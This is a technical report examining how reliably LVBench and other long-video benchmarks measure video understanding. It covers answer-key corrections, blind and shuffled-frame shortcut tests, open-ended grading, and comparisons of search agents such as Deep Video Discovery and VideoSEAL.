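Rewriting an option's text doesn't affect a model's score if the correct letter stays the same. When the correct answer moved to another option, a model gained a correct answer if it had picked the new option, lost one if it had picked the old option, and was unaffected if it had picked either of the other two. These gains and losses partly cancel, and Gemini's rise of 0.8 percentage points is a net gain of only 12 questions. If only the 94 moved answers could affect its score, it could have gained or lost at most about six percentage points.

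Gaia had a net gain of 62 questions. On the same assumption, it must have picked the annotators' new answer on at least 62 of the 94 moved questions, while Gemini did so on at most 53. Gaia might look at the relevant clip more closely, as the annotators did, or Gemini might have absorbed some of the old key. A third possible explanation is bias, since OnDeck AI paid for the corrections and its own product benefited most, moving from two points behind Gemini to more than one point ahead. Piercy and colleagues say they don't offer the new key as evidence about which system is better, and it shouldn't be read that way.

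Showing the annotators the published answer could also leave some errors in place. They had already written their own answers, which is a good safeguard, but somebody who has just seen the official answer is more likely to decide that it means the same thing as theirs. The annotators could also have marked correct answers as wrong, since a firm hired to find errors has a reason to find some.

#### The nineteen "unanswerable" questions

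The published percentages are precise enough to recover how many questions each system got right, with and without the 19 that the annotators removed. Gemini matched the published key on 1,303 of the 1,549 questions and on 1,287 of the remaining 1,530, so it matched the key on 16 of the 19 questions that are supposed to have no answer. Gaia matched it on 17 of them, while guessing would match it on about five.

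Most of these questions can probably be answered from the footage after all, at least well enough to pick the best of four options. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for this result, because Gemini got only 7 of the 19 right without the video. The annotators may have applied a stricter standard or missed something, so the corrected key isn't definitive.

The corrected key also gives some evidence about memorisation more generally. A model that had memorised the published answers would lose points when the wrong ones were corrected, but Gemini's blind score rose by 17 questions. A model could still have memorised a small part of the key without it showing up here, so this isn't proof. However, memorised answers are unlikely to account for most of the 15 points above chance. With the corrected answers, 28% of Gemini's margin over chance remains without the video, slightly more than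 before.

### Answering in one's own words

To remove any help from the options, Piercy and colleagues gave the systems only the video and the question. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, marked the free-form answers from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. An answer counted as correct if it got at least 80.

The re-test included Gemini, Gaia and two published search agents. Deep Video Discovery (DVD) relies on written descriptions of the video, and Active Video Perception (AVP) works without them.

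| System on LVBench | With options | No options, Claude as judge | No options, GPT as judge | No options, answer matched to an option afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| Gaia | 82.3% | 58.7% | 53.3% | 67.8% |
| DVD | 73.7% | 50.8% | 46.0% | 58.3% |
| AVP | 76.3% | 47.2% | 38.9% | 56.5% |

Without the options, Gemini loses 20 points when Claude marks its answers and 28 when GPT marks the same answers. The choice of 80 as the pass mark matters just as much. Across all the benchmarks and systems, the average gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is 13 points with a pass mark of 50, 29 with 80, and 42 with 90. Most answers get partial marks, so there is no natural place to draw the line. The judge is told to give between 60 and 80 for a count that is off by one, so whether "two hostesses" passes when there were three depends largely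 on the pass mark.

LVBench's annotators wrote their questions to go with four options, and some make little sense without them, so an open-ended score is not a cleaner version of the multiple-choice score. One item describes a group of tribal musicians who play a huge drum together, then asks the model to complete "All of the drummers ____." The expected answer is that they play synchronously most of the time, but a model could complete the sentence truthfully in many other ways and get no credit. VideoEval-Pro, a benchmark designed for open-ended questions, also finds a large gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores.

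The last column of the table is meant to separate the marking problem from the rest. Here another language model gets the question, the four options and the free-form answer, but not the video, and picks the option closest in meaning. It can also reply that none fits, which counts as wrong. It did this for 12.6% of Gemini's answers. Gemini scores 67.7% this way. Guessing on the unmatched answers would add about three points, which would still leave Gemini about 13 points below its score when it sees the options itself.

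### Showing the options at the last step

There are two possible reasons the options help a search agent so much. The agent may use them to decide what to look for, and so find better evidence. For example, if the question is what a man buys at a market and the options are fish, flowers, a hat and a lamp, the agent can search for those four things. Or the agent may find the same evidence either way, and the options only help it choose an answer at the end.

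Piercy and colleagues designed a method to separate these, which they call option-delayed replay. It works like this:

1. The agent answers the question without options. At each step it picks an action, such as searching for a clip or inspecting some frames, and the software records the action and its result.
2. The software restores the agent to a chosen point in this record. The agent has its earlier actions and observations in front of it, as if it had never stopped.
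3. The software adds the four options to the question.
4. The agent carries on from there. If the chosen point is halfway, it can continue to search. If it is the end, all that the agent can do is select an option.

In the version that shows the options at the end, the search is identical to the one in the run without options, so any improvement over the matched score must come from the final choice.

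| Agent on LVBench | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the last step | Never, matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 82.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| DVD | 73.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| AVP | 76.3% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |

Most of the advantage of seeing the options comes from the final choice. Gaia scores 14.5 points higher when it sees the options from the start than when its answer is matched to an option afterwards. Showing the options only at the last step recovers 11.4 of those points, or nearly four fifths. The share is about the same for DVD, and AVP recovers the whole difference. For all three agents on all six benchmarks, the score with options shown only at the last step is within 3.4 points of the normal multiple-choice score.

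The small remaining difference may be real on LVBench. Gaia and DVD each lose a little over three points when they have to search without the options, and the 95% confidence intervals (1.6 to 4.8 points for Gaia, 1.4 to 5.4 for DVD) exclude zero. These are the two largest losses in the study. LVBench's videos are hour-long, so knowing what to look for plausibly helps more there than in a three-minute clip.

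Piercy and colleagues found that when the options appear halfway through, agents search for new clips more often (10.1% of next actions, compared with 4.0%) and spend fewer steps inspecting frames. They don't stop sooner, and the typical agent keeps looking at the same part of the video. Two control experiments suggest that the replay procedure doesn't distort the scores. Scores showed no consistent difference when a saved run was resumed without options, or when the agent was run afresh and shown the options only at its final step, though the fresh runs scored slightly higher.

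This means that the agents' searches don't depend much on hints from the options. But the method hides the options only during the search, so an agent making its final choice can still use all the clues in the wording that let Gemini score 40% without the video. An agent that found nothing useful in an hour of video would score about the same on the benchmark as the blind model, and its result would look like a partial success. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

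Ma and colleagues independently arrived at a similar design. Their agent, VTree, decides where to look and when it has seen enough without access to the options, so that their wording can't steer the search. It receives the options only when it has to answer. VTree scored 84.4%, so an agent can reach a top score with the options hidden during the search. Ma and colleagues didn't test a version that sees the options earlier, so we can't tell from their result whether hiding them lowers the score. The agents in *VideoTapestry* do receive the options while they are still gathering evidence.

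### Do the models hear the video?

Models have changed since 2024, when LVBench set the rule that a video must make sense without sound. Google DeepMind lists audio among the inputs Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts, and agents can transcribe speech.

Some recent scores were obtained with sound. Ma and colleagues give VTree no subtitle files and describe this as testing "without subtitles", but the agent has its underlying model transcribe the soundtrack and uses the transcript as evidence. Its 84.4% therefore depends partly on the soundtrack. Piercy and colleagues supplied sound for some of their six benchmarks but muted it for the black-screen test, so that test does not measure how many LVBench questions a model could answer from the soundtrack alone. That number would be interesting because narrators often say what is on the screen.

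The best available estimate of how much sound helps comes from DVD, which *VideoTapestry* lists at 74.2% on LVBench and 76.0% with transcripts added. That gain of 1.8 points, or about 28 questions, isn't much bigger than the 1.5-point difference between AVP's published score of 74.8% and the 76.3% that Piercy and colleagues got when they re-ran it with the original code.

The gain varies by question type, though. With transcripts, DVD's score rises from 74.1% to 84.5% on summarisation questions but falls slightly on reasoning questions. There are only 58 summarisation questions, so the ten-point gain amounts to six questions. Some gain is expected, since someone who has read everything said in a programme can usually summarise it. On 200 questions from another benchmark, Video-MME, removing the transcripts from VideoTapestry's agents lowered their score by 5.5 points, so LVBench's rule about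 sound may have done some good. But sound gives a model an advantage of perhaps two points over video alone.

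## Search agents on LVBench: finding a clip or reasoning over the whole video

Agents score almost as well when they search without seeing the answer options, so their searches must be finding something useful. How hard that is depends on how much of the video each question needs, which LVBench's clue durations roughly measure.

### How long the clues are

*WorldMM* lists accuracy separately for questions with short, medium and long clues, but not how many questions are in each group. The counts can be recovered, because every percentage must correspond to a whole number of questions. Only one split of the 1,534 tagged questions fits:

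| Clue duration | Questions | Share | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | WorldMM, using GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 949 | 62% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | 381 | 25% | 52.2% | 59.1% | 65.4% |
| Over 5 minutes | 204 | 13% | 65.2% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| All tagged questions | 1,534 | 100% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 61.9% |

About six in ten questions need less than half a minute of footage, which is under 1% of the average video. At most 13% need more than five minutes, and the true share is probably lower because a clue duration can include the gaps between events.

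The questions with the longest clues are also the easiest, so long evidence isn't what makes LVBench hard for these models. GPT-5 received up to 768 frames, about five seconds apart in a video of average length, so it could miss a brief clue but would get more than fifty frames of a five-minute clue. Questions about long stretches may also ask for the gist, which is easier to guess from the options.

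WorldMM writes text summaries of a video at four timescales, from ten seconds to ten minutes, and searches them to answer questions. It answered 22 more questions correctly than GPT-5 alone. It got eight fewer right among questions with short clues, but 24 more among those with medium clues and six more among those with long clues. This pattern suggests that memory helps, but the soundtrack could explain the whole gain, because the summaries also draw on transcripts of it, which GPT-5 alone didn't get.

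### Deep Video Discovery: searching through captions

The agent that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep Video Discovery* treats a video as a collection of short clips to search. It works like this:

1. Software cuts the video into five-second clips, about 820 for an average LVBench video, and takes two frames per second.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a caption for each clip. It also keeps a running list of the people and objects in the video, with their appearance, their actions and the times they are on screen.
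3. Another model turns each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent has now built its database, and it can reuse the captions for every question about that video.
4. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reads the question and chooses an action. *Global browse* returns the running list and a summary of events that bear on the question. *Clip search* takes a phrase that o3 writes and returns the clips whose captions match it best, 16 by default. *Frame inspect* takes a time range and a question, and answers the question from up to 50 frames in that range.
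5. o3 reads the result and chooses again, until it decides to answer or reaches the limit of 15 steps.

This agent scored 74.2% on LVBench, compared with 57.1% for o3 answering directly from 256 evenly spaced frames. Some of the 17-point gain comes from the agent's captioning stage, which covers about 8,200 frames of an average video, 32 times as many as o3 received on its own.

Zhang and colleagues removed tools one at a time from a cheaper version, which used transcripts and scored 71.9%. Removing clip search hurt most, lowering the score to 59.6%. Removing frame inspection lowered it to 63.5%, and removing global browse, which gives an overview of the whole video, lowered it only to 69.0%.

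On over half of the questions, the agent ran at most two consecutive clip searches and two consecutive frame inspections, and it was usually right. It was less accurate when it searched for longer. Most of its failures came when it ran more than three clip searches in a row without reaching a conclusion, for example because the captions had left out the detail it needed.

### Active Video Perception: searching without captions

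*Active Video Perception* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does not use captions, because a caption written before the question is known may leave out what the question is about. Its agent has three parts, all run by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A planner decides what to look for, which stretch of the video to load, and at what frame rate and resolution. An observer watches that stretch and writes time-stamped notes. A reflector then rates from 0 to 1 how well the notes support an answer. If the rating is below 0.7, the planner tries again, for up to three rounds.

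#### Two LVBench questions, step by step

The planner's published instructions are specific enough to work through a question by hand. Take the LVBench question about what happens between 1:58 and 2:46:

1. The instructions class "what" questions as factual, and tell the planner to load exactly the stated range at about two frames per second. That makes 96 frames, or between 6,300 and 24,800 tokens, depending on the resolution.
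2. The observer describes the 48 seconds.
3. The reflector compares the description with the options. If it is confident enough, the agent answers, and it never loads the rest of the video.

The question about why a cat looks so happy at a sewing machine gives no time, so the agent has to search:

1. The planner orders a coarse scan of the whole video. At one frame every four seconds and low resolution, a video of average length takes about 1,000 frames and 68,000 tokens.
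2. The observer notes when a cat appears at a sewing machine.
3. The reflector probably finds that the notes locate the scene but don't explain the cat's mood, and asks for another look.
4. The planner loads the scene at a higher frame rate. For "why" questions with a known time, the instructions add 15 to 30 seconds on either side. This could matter here, because the correct option is that the boy comes, and he may arrive just before or after the cat looks happy.

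After the second step, the search has narrowed from an hour of video to a clip of perhaps a minute. Wang, Zhou and colleagues show a similar run on a different question, about where a monument first appears on screen. The agent scanned the video at one frame every two seconds, narrowed the search to ten seconds, judged its evidence too vague, and found the monument in the upper left of the frame when it looked again.

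#### What the extra looks are worth

The agent scored 74.8% on LVBench, compared with 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro answering directly from the full video. Most of the gain came from the plan and a single look, which reached 72.6%. The second and third rounds added 2.2 points, or about 34 questions.

The newer agent also took only 145 seconds and 132,500 input tokens per question, while Deep Video Discovery took 791 seconds and about 1.07 million tokens, mostly for captioning. Captions can be reused, so the time saving shrinks when people ask many questions about one video. With 15 questions per video, about LVBench's average, the newer agent saves only 26.5% of the time.

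Wang, Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 of their agent's failures on LVBench. They attributed 76% to the observer misperceiving the footage, 16% to the reflector and 8% to the planner. These categories can overlap, though. In one failure they describe, the observer missed a three-point shot it was supposed to count in a basketball video, but the planner had chosen a coarse scan to save computation, so the failure could also be classed as a planning error.

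### Agents against a model that reads the whole video

By late 2026, several newer agents had overtaken both of these. The table lists the strongest, along with WorldMM, and shows how a model used by each agent scores when it answers directly. Most of the figures come from the comparison in *VideoTapestry*.

| Agent | Models behind it | Agent's score | Direct score of a model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
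| VTree | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.4% | n/a |
| VideoTapestry | GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 64.3% (50 frames) |
| VideoARM | o3, GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 57.1% (o3, 256 frames) |
| VideoXAgent | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 78.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Route2Look | GPT-5 | 75.4% | 60.4% (up to 768 frames) |
| Active Video Perception | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8% | 67.4% (full-length video) |
| Deep Video Discovery | o3, GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 57.1% (o3, 256 frames) |
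| WorldMM | GPT-5 | 61.9% | 60.4% (up to 768 frames) |

The largest gains are over models that received very little of the video. GPT-5.5 received only 50 frames, the upload limit of the software connecting it to the video. The gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the full-length video, is 7.4 points. VideoXAgent scores slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro used directly, but the comparison may be unfair because the agent worked without sound and Gemini may have had it.

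Gemini 3.6 Flash, which simply reads the video at up to one frame per second, scores 84.1%. Only VTree scores higher, by 0.3 points, and it also uses a transcript of the soundtrack. So search is one way to get a high LVBench score, but a strong model with enough frames doesn't seem to need it. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash is newer than most of the models behind these agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. A proper test would run the same strong model with and without search.

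Search still saves a lot of computation. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoXAgent, which builds no database in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 plans the search and calls on more than 60 tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does most of the visual analysis. On LVBench, the agent's visual models examine an average of 61 frames per question, about 1.5% of the frames a model would get at one frame per second. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scores about the same, 76.4%, by reading the video directly with about 96,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues put the context of their planning model at about 55,000 tokens.

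The gains also depend on the type of question. VideoTapestry's agent scores 40 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone on temporal grounding questions, but only five points higher on reasoning questions. Temporal grounding makes up one in seven questions but about a third of the overall gain, probably because those questions often state a time and an agent can go straight to it. With 50 frames, GPT-5.5 already got 72.7% of the reasoning questions right, its best result on any type. Deep Video Discovery fits this pattern less well, since it gained 20 points over o3 on reasoning questions. But reasoning is the lowest-scoring type for Deep Video Discovery, VideoTapestry and Active Video Perception.

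### Is finding the clip enough?

In *VideoSEAL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to answering this. For each LVBench question with a marked clue, they gave a small vision model a single 16-second clip. The clip came from inside the marked stretch in one condition and from a random, non-overlapping part of the video in the other. The model could refuse to answer if the clip wasn't sufficient.

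| Model and clip | Questions it answered | Correct when it answered | Correct out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clip from the clue | 78.4% | 72.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unrelated clip | 24.2% | 61.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, clip from the clue | 73.5% | 84.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unrelated clip | 14.6% | 53.5% | 7.8% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so every refusal counts as wrong. Even so, the older model did much better with 16 seconds from the right place than with the whole video, on which it scored 39.4%. The newer model scored 50.6% on the whole video. A small model can apparently answer well over half of LVBench's questions from one short clip if it is given the right one.

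This is the best evidence that LVBench mostly tests whether a system can find short clips. It fits the clue durations, the importance of clip search in Deep Video Discovery and the 61 frames that VideoXAgent needs. On this view, we can infer from a score of 80% that a system can locate a moment and read it correctly, but we learn little about whether it could follow a plot.

However, the same experiment shows that finding the clip is a large part of the difficulty, since both models lost at least 11 points when they had to work from the whole video. Normally nobody marks the relevant 16 seconds, so an agent has to turn the question into something it can search for, notice when it has found a similar but wrong scene, and judge when to stop. Zhang and colleagues showed how much this matters by replacing o3 with GPT-4o as the model that directs the search, with the same captions, which lowered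 the score from 76.0% to 62.3%. GPT-4o kept to a short, simple search on 91.4% of questions and tended to answer too early.

Finding an incident in a day of security footage requires the ability to locate the relevant clip in a long video, which short videos can't test. LVBench therefore seems to be a better test of long-video search than of long-video reasoning, which few of its questions require.

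A search agent's correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence was in one clip, because the agent can visit several places in the video and combine what it finds. In one run shown in *VideoTapestry*, the agents checked who was performing in two piano scenes about 25 minutes apart before they answered. To know how often this happens on LVBench, researchers would have to record how many separate clips each correct answer relied on. Some newer benchmarks use questions designed to require several clips.

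### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also answer correctly without having found the evidence at all. Qiu and colleagues measured this on LVBench in two ways:

- The *temporal* measure checks whether any stretch of video that the agent retrieved or inspected overlaps the marked clue. The overlap must be at least 5% of the total time that the two stretches cover together.
- The *semantic* measure uses a language model as a judge. It reads the record of the search and decides whether the results support the agent's answer.

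They then counted how many of an agent's correct answers failed each check. The last column below, added for this report, shows the share of correct answers that would be lucky under the usual correction for guessing.

| Agent | LVBench score | Correct, but missed the clue | Correct, but unsupported | Expected from lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVT | 41.3% | 88.9% | 70.8% | 47% |
| VideoAgent | 42.3% | 83.8% | 47.1% | 45% |
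| DrVideo | 51.4% | 54.7% | 41.4% | 32% |
| VideoSEAL | 55.1% | 40.6% | 11.3% | 27% |

VideoAgent's rate of unsupported answers is about what guessing would produce. LongVT's rate is much higher, so LongVT must often have picked the right option using general knowledge or the wording.

The temporal measure is too strict for long clues. A 16-second clip can't cover 5% of a clue longer than 320 seconds, even if the whole clip falls within the clue, and the measure doesn't add up coverage from several clips. Most of the 204 questions with clues over five minutes are therefore very hard to pass with short clips. An agent also fails the measure if it loads ten minutes of video around a 20-second clue.

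VideoSEAL, the researchers' own agent, splits the work between two models. A planner searches the video and submits clips. A separate vision model, the inspector, sees only the question and the submitted clip, and decides whether the clip is sufficient. Only the inspector can answer. With the same models and training, this split raised the LVBench score from 48.2% to 54.1%, and rewarding the planner for finding the marked clue during training raised it to 55.1%. As with Active Video Perception, a stronger vision model helped more than a stronger planner. Replacing the small inspector with Gemini 3 Flash brought the score to 69.9%, whereas replacing the planner with it brought the score to 59.4%.

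VideoSEAL's low rate of unsupported answers is less impressive than it looks, because the judge reads the inspector's reply, which includes its proposed answer. The judge will therefore nearly always find support, even if the inspector guessed. The inspector does sometimes guess, since the model in that role answered a quarter of the questions from an unrelated clip. By the temporal measure, which avoids this problem, VideoSEAL gave two in five of its correct answers without reaching the marked clue. Some of those may be legitimate, because a video can show the same fact more than once and the annotators marked only one stretch.

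Qiu and colleagues also found that VideoAgent's and DrVideo's answers were less well supported after longer searches. They argue that a long, cluttered record leads a model to settle on a plausible answer. But harder questions also take longer to search, which would produce the same pattern.

All of these agents score far below the best systems of 2026. At a score of 81.5%, random guessing could account for only about 8% of the correct answers, though hints in the wording could account for more. A check like the temporal measure, adjusted for long clues, would show how often the strongest agents answer correctly without reaching the evidence.

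## Video-Index: the same shortcut tests on 115 benchmarks

A blind score of 37% or 40% on LVBench is hard to judge on its own, because a model can get some questions right on any benchmark with answer options without seeing the video. The best available comparison is *Video-Index*. Song and colleagues counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, found public data for 342, and kept the 115 that are in English, use answer options and don't need sound. They ran the same shortcut tests on about 300 questions from each. In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) also re-examine existing benchmarks instead of building another, because they say nobody can easily tell whether better scores come from better vision, better reasoning about language or more general knowledge.

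### Five levels of attack

Song and colleagues call a model or rule that answers without the intended ability an attacker. They sort their attackers into five levels, each with more access than the one before:

1. *Option.* The attackers get the answer options and nothing else. One always picks the most common position for the right answer. The other is Claude Opus 5. On ExAct, a benchmark about physical skills, Claude picked the right option for 240 of 300 questions without seeing the questions. In one of them, the right option is the only one that says "participant" instead of "player", and the only one that gives no reason for its advice.
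2. *Text.* Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each read the question and the options. This is the blind test. One question asks for a suitable title for a video, and only one of the eleven options names a specific work, the series *Black Mirror*.
3. *Pool.* The attackers also see other questions from the benchmark with their answers. One copies the answer of a nearly identical question, one gives a small language model the eight most similar questions, and one learns patterns in the answers. TimeScope asks what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee twice, with the same options, once about a three-minute video and once about an hour-long one.
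4. *Frame.* Gemini 3.5 Flash sees the middle frame of the video. Separately, a small image model describes each of 32 frames in a sentence, without knowing the question, and Claude Opus 5 answers from these captions.
5. *Order.* Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B see 32 frames in random order or, in a second test, 32 frames from one tenth of the video.

### When a benchmark breaks

The *exploitability* of a benchmark at a given level is the margin over chance of the best attacker up to that level:

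exploitability = best attacker's accuracy − chance level

Song and colleagues compare this with a reference, which is usually Gemini 3.5 Flash answering from 32 frames in the right order. A benchmark breaks at the first level where

exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance level − 5 points.

Chance appears on both sides and cancels out, so a benchmark counts as broken when an attacker scores within five points of the model given the video. Five points is roughly the margin of error on a score from 300 questions.

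On LVBench, the reference scored 45.6%, so under this rule an attacker needs a margin of at least 45.6 − 25 − 5 = 15.6 points to break the benchmark.

- With the options alone, the best attacker reaches 8 points.
- With the question as well, it reaches 12.
- Other LVBench questions don't help, so the figure stays at 12.
- With captions of 32 frames, Claude scores 46.7%, a margin of 22 points. LVBench therefore breaks at the frame level.

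The benchmark passed the single-frame test, in which Gemini scored 38.3%, a margin of 13.3 points. It failed the caption test, in which Claude scored higher reading captions of 32 frames than Gemini did looking at the frames themselves.

That result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Claude scores 58.7% on LVBench when it looks at the 32 frames itself. With that score as the reference, an attacker would need 28.7 points to break the benchmark, and none gets above 22, so LVBench would survive all five levels. It breaks in the main results partly because the attacks there used a stronger model.

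The rule has another odd consequence for very hard benchmarks. On HourVideo, a benchmark of hour-long recordings from body-worn cameras, the reference scores 21.2% where chance is 20%. This puts the threshold below zero, so HourVideo counts as broken at the option level, although a model gains only three points from seeing the options. Song and colleagues switch to 128 frames for long-video benchmarks where the reference is this close to chance, but on HourVideo the reference still scores 21%. Here "broken" reflects the reference's failure at the task rather than leaky options.

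### How many survive

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 break before the attackers are given any frames, and 38 survive every level. Song and colleagues repeated the count with Claude Opus 5 as the reference throughout, and again with only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark claims to test. In that last version, shuffled or shortened video counts only against benchmarks about time, and the blind test doesn't count against benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

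| First breaks at | Main results | Claude Opus 5 as reference | Only attacks that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Text | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Pool | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Frame | 27 | 22 | 33 |
| Order | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Never | 38 | 48 | 53 |

The number of surviving benchmarks is also sensitive to the five-point tolerance. It is 38 at five points, but 45 at three points and 19 at eight. The number that break before any frame is shown varies less, from 33 at three points to 49 at eight.

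Newer benchmarks break earlier. Of those released through 2024, 5 of 26 (19%) break before any frame is shown, compared with 30 of 89 (34%) from 2025 and 2026. The rise comes from the text and pool levels, where newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because more builders now use language models to write questions and options, which can leave the answer recoverable from the text. This is plausible, but the evidence for the trend is modest, because there are only 26 older benchmarks and newer ones would have had about 14 of the 18 breaks if these had fallen evenly across all the benchmarks.

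The two models that were best at exploiting shortcuts, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are from 2026. Models as good as Claude at answering without the video did not exist when most of the older benchmarks came out, so a benchmark can fail these tests even if its builders were careful. On LVBench, the score without video is 37.3%, only four points below the best score any model with video achieved in 2024.

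### Twelve long-video benchmarks side by side

The table gives scores for LVBench and eleven other benchmarks that include long videos. The two 32-frame columns come from different models, but Song and colleagues don't label them by model. The lower scores fit the published thresholds for the reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the higher ones nearly match a separate test of Claude Opus 5. Four benchmarks have only a Claude score, and their breaking levels are consistent with Claude being the reference.

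| Benchmark | Chance | No video | One frame | 32 frames, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32 frames, Claude Opus 5 | Breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 25.0% | 37.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% | 58.7% | Frame |
| VideoEval-Pro | 24.6% | 35.3% | 37.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% | Frame |
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 80.0% | Frame or order |
| Video-MME-v2 | 12.7% | 29.3% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 48.0% | Frame |
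| LongVideoBench | 21.4% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 76.3% | Frame |
| MLVU | 25.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 64.6% | 74.7% | Frame |
| CG-Bench | 14.6% | 47.5% | 51.7% | n/a | 56.7% | Frame |
| HERBench | 20.0% | 48.0% | 49.7% | n/a | 55.7% | Frame |
| TimeScope | 16.7% | 40.3% | 42.3% | 52.6% | 64.0% | Pool |
| HLV-1K | 25.0% | 67.0% | 65.5% | n/a | 68.9% | Text |
| ALLVB | 20.0% | 73.3% | 70.3% | n/a | 72.7% | Text |
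| HourVideo | 20.0% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 21.2% | 24.0% | Option |

(Video-MME's level follows from its other scores. It is not among the survivors, and its blind score is too low to break it.)

Without the video, a model scores 12 points above chance on LVBench. Only VideoEval-Pro and HourVideo have smaller margins, and the other eleven benchmarks average about 28 points. Whatever the faults of its text filter, LVBench's wording gives away less than that of most of these benchmarks. Another table by Song and colleagues puts LVBench just 3.7 points above chance without the video, presumably for the weaker of the two models tested this way. If so, two strong models from the same year differ by nearly nine points on the same test, and a single score of this kind depends as much on the model as on the benchmark.

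On ALLVB, the worst case, a model given only the text scores slightly higher than one also given 32 frames. On the same 300 questions, adding the frames corrected 28 wrong answers but made 30 right answers wrong.

One frame adds almost nothing, about half a point on average across the twelve. On hour-long videos that proves little, because one frame rarely shows the relevant moment. (The blind and one-frame scores may also come from different models, which makes gaps of a few points unreliable.)

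The labels that Song and colleagues gave the benchmarks are more informative about what the questions test. Claude Opus 5 read a sample of questions from each benchmark, with the options and answers but no frames, and named the main ability each question requires. Each benchmark then got the label that most of its sampled questions had. LVBench was labelled a test of perception, not of temporal understanding or reasoning, as were MLVU, LongVideoBench, ALLVB, HLV-1K, CG-Bench, HERBench and VideoEval-Pro. LVBench's label agrees with the evidence from search agents that most of its questions depend on finding and reading one short clip.

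### What shuffled frames preserve

Song and colleagues tested shuffled frames on 51 of the benchmarks that remained after the first four levels. On the median benchmark, shuffling left the model with 96% of its accuracy on ordered frames. With 32 frames from a single tenth of the video, it kept 78%. On six of 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning, the model kept more than 90% of its score when the frames were shuffled.

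These percentages understate the loss because they include the points that guessing would earn. A model that guesses every answer keeps 100% of its accuracy when the frames are shuffled. On LVBench, 91% of the accuracy remains after shuffling, which takes Gemini from 45.6% to about 41.5%. Its margin over the 25% expected from guessing falls from 20.6 points to 16.5, a loss of a fifth. With a tenth of the video, 72% of the raw LVBench score remains, but only about 38% of the margin over chance.

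Even so, a fifth is a small loss for a benchmark whose annotators chose videos partly because their events happen in chronological order. But at one frame every two minutes, the frames may give the model little order to use.

### Near-duplicates, and answers that travel

At least half the questions in 63 of the benchmarks are near-duplicates of others. Song and colleagues also estimated how many distinct questions a benchmark effectively contains. For 200 questions, they multiply the similarity of each pair of videos by the similarity of the two questions' wording, which gives a 200 × 200 table *K*. The effective number of questions is

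exp(−Σ *λ* log *λ*),

where the *λ* are the eigenvalues of *K*/200. If all 200 questions were identical, there would be one eigenvalue of 1 and the result would be 1. If they had nothing in common, it would be 200. The median benchmark scores 32, and LVBench scores 30.

The measure is less damning than it sounds, because language and image models rarely give similarity scores near zero, even for unrelated items. The most varied of the benchmarks only reaches 70. By the near-duplicate measure, 67.5% of LVBench's questions resemble another one, but a stricter check, which looks for the same video, options and answer, removed only one of the 300 sampled questions. The software can rate two questions about the same cartoon as similar even when their answers are unrelated, so other LVBench questions don't help an attacker.

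When the small language model could look up similar questions and answers from the other benchmarks in the collection, it scored about 63% on LVBench without seeing any video frames, which raised its margin over chance to 38 points. The likely reason is that later benchmarks reuse LVBench's questions. VideoEval-Pro, for example, shares some with it. The published breaking levels evidently don't count this attack, since LVBench would otherwise break at the pool level.

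Even if LVBench's own answer file is kept out of the training data, a model could get a high score by learning the answers from other benchmarks that contain the same questions with the same answers. The test shows that the answers are available in more than one place, but not that any company's model has learned them this way.

### Thirty-two frames or six hundred

The most serious weakness of the main results is that the reference is given only 32 frames. When those frames miss most of the evidence, the reference scores low and an attacker can easily come close to its score. This makes hour-long benchmarks look weaker in the comparison than they are.

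Song and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 with more frames on the 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Its score rose by at least five points on 18 of them and was still rising on 9 at 600 frames, the most a request allows. The last two columns below apply the breaking rule to Claude's 600-frame scores. Song and colleagues don't publish this recount, but it follows from their figures.

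| Benchmark | 32 frames | 128 | 512 | 600 | Margin needed to break it at 600 | Best attacker's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 57% | 64% | 74% | 75% | 45 | 22 |
| VideoEval-Pro | 55% | 67% | 76% | 76% | 46 | 23 |
| MLVU | 75% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 57 | 41 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 46% | 58% | 61% | 60% | 42 | 24 |
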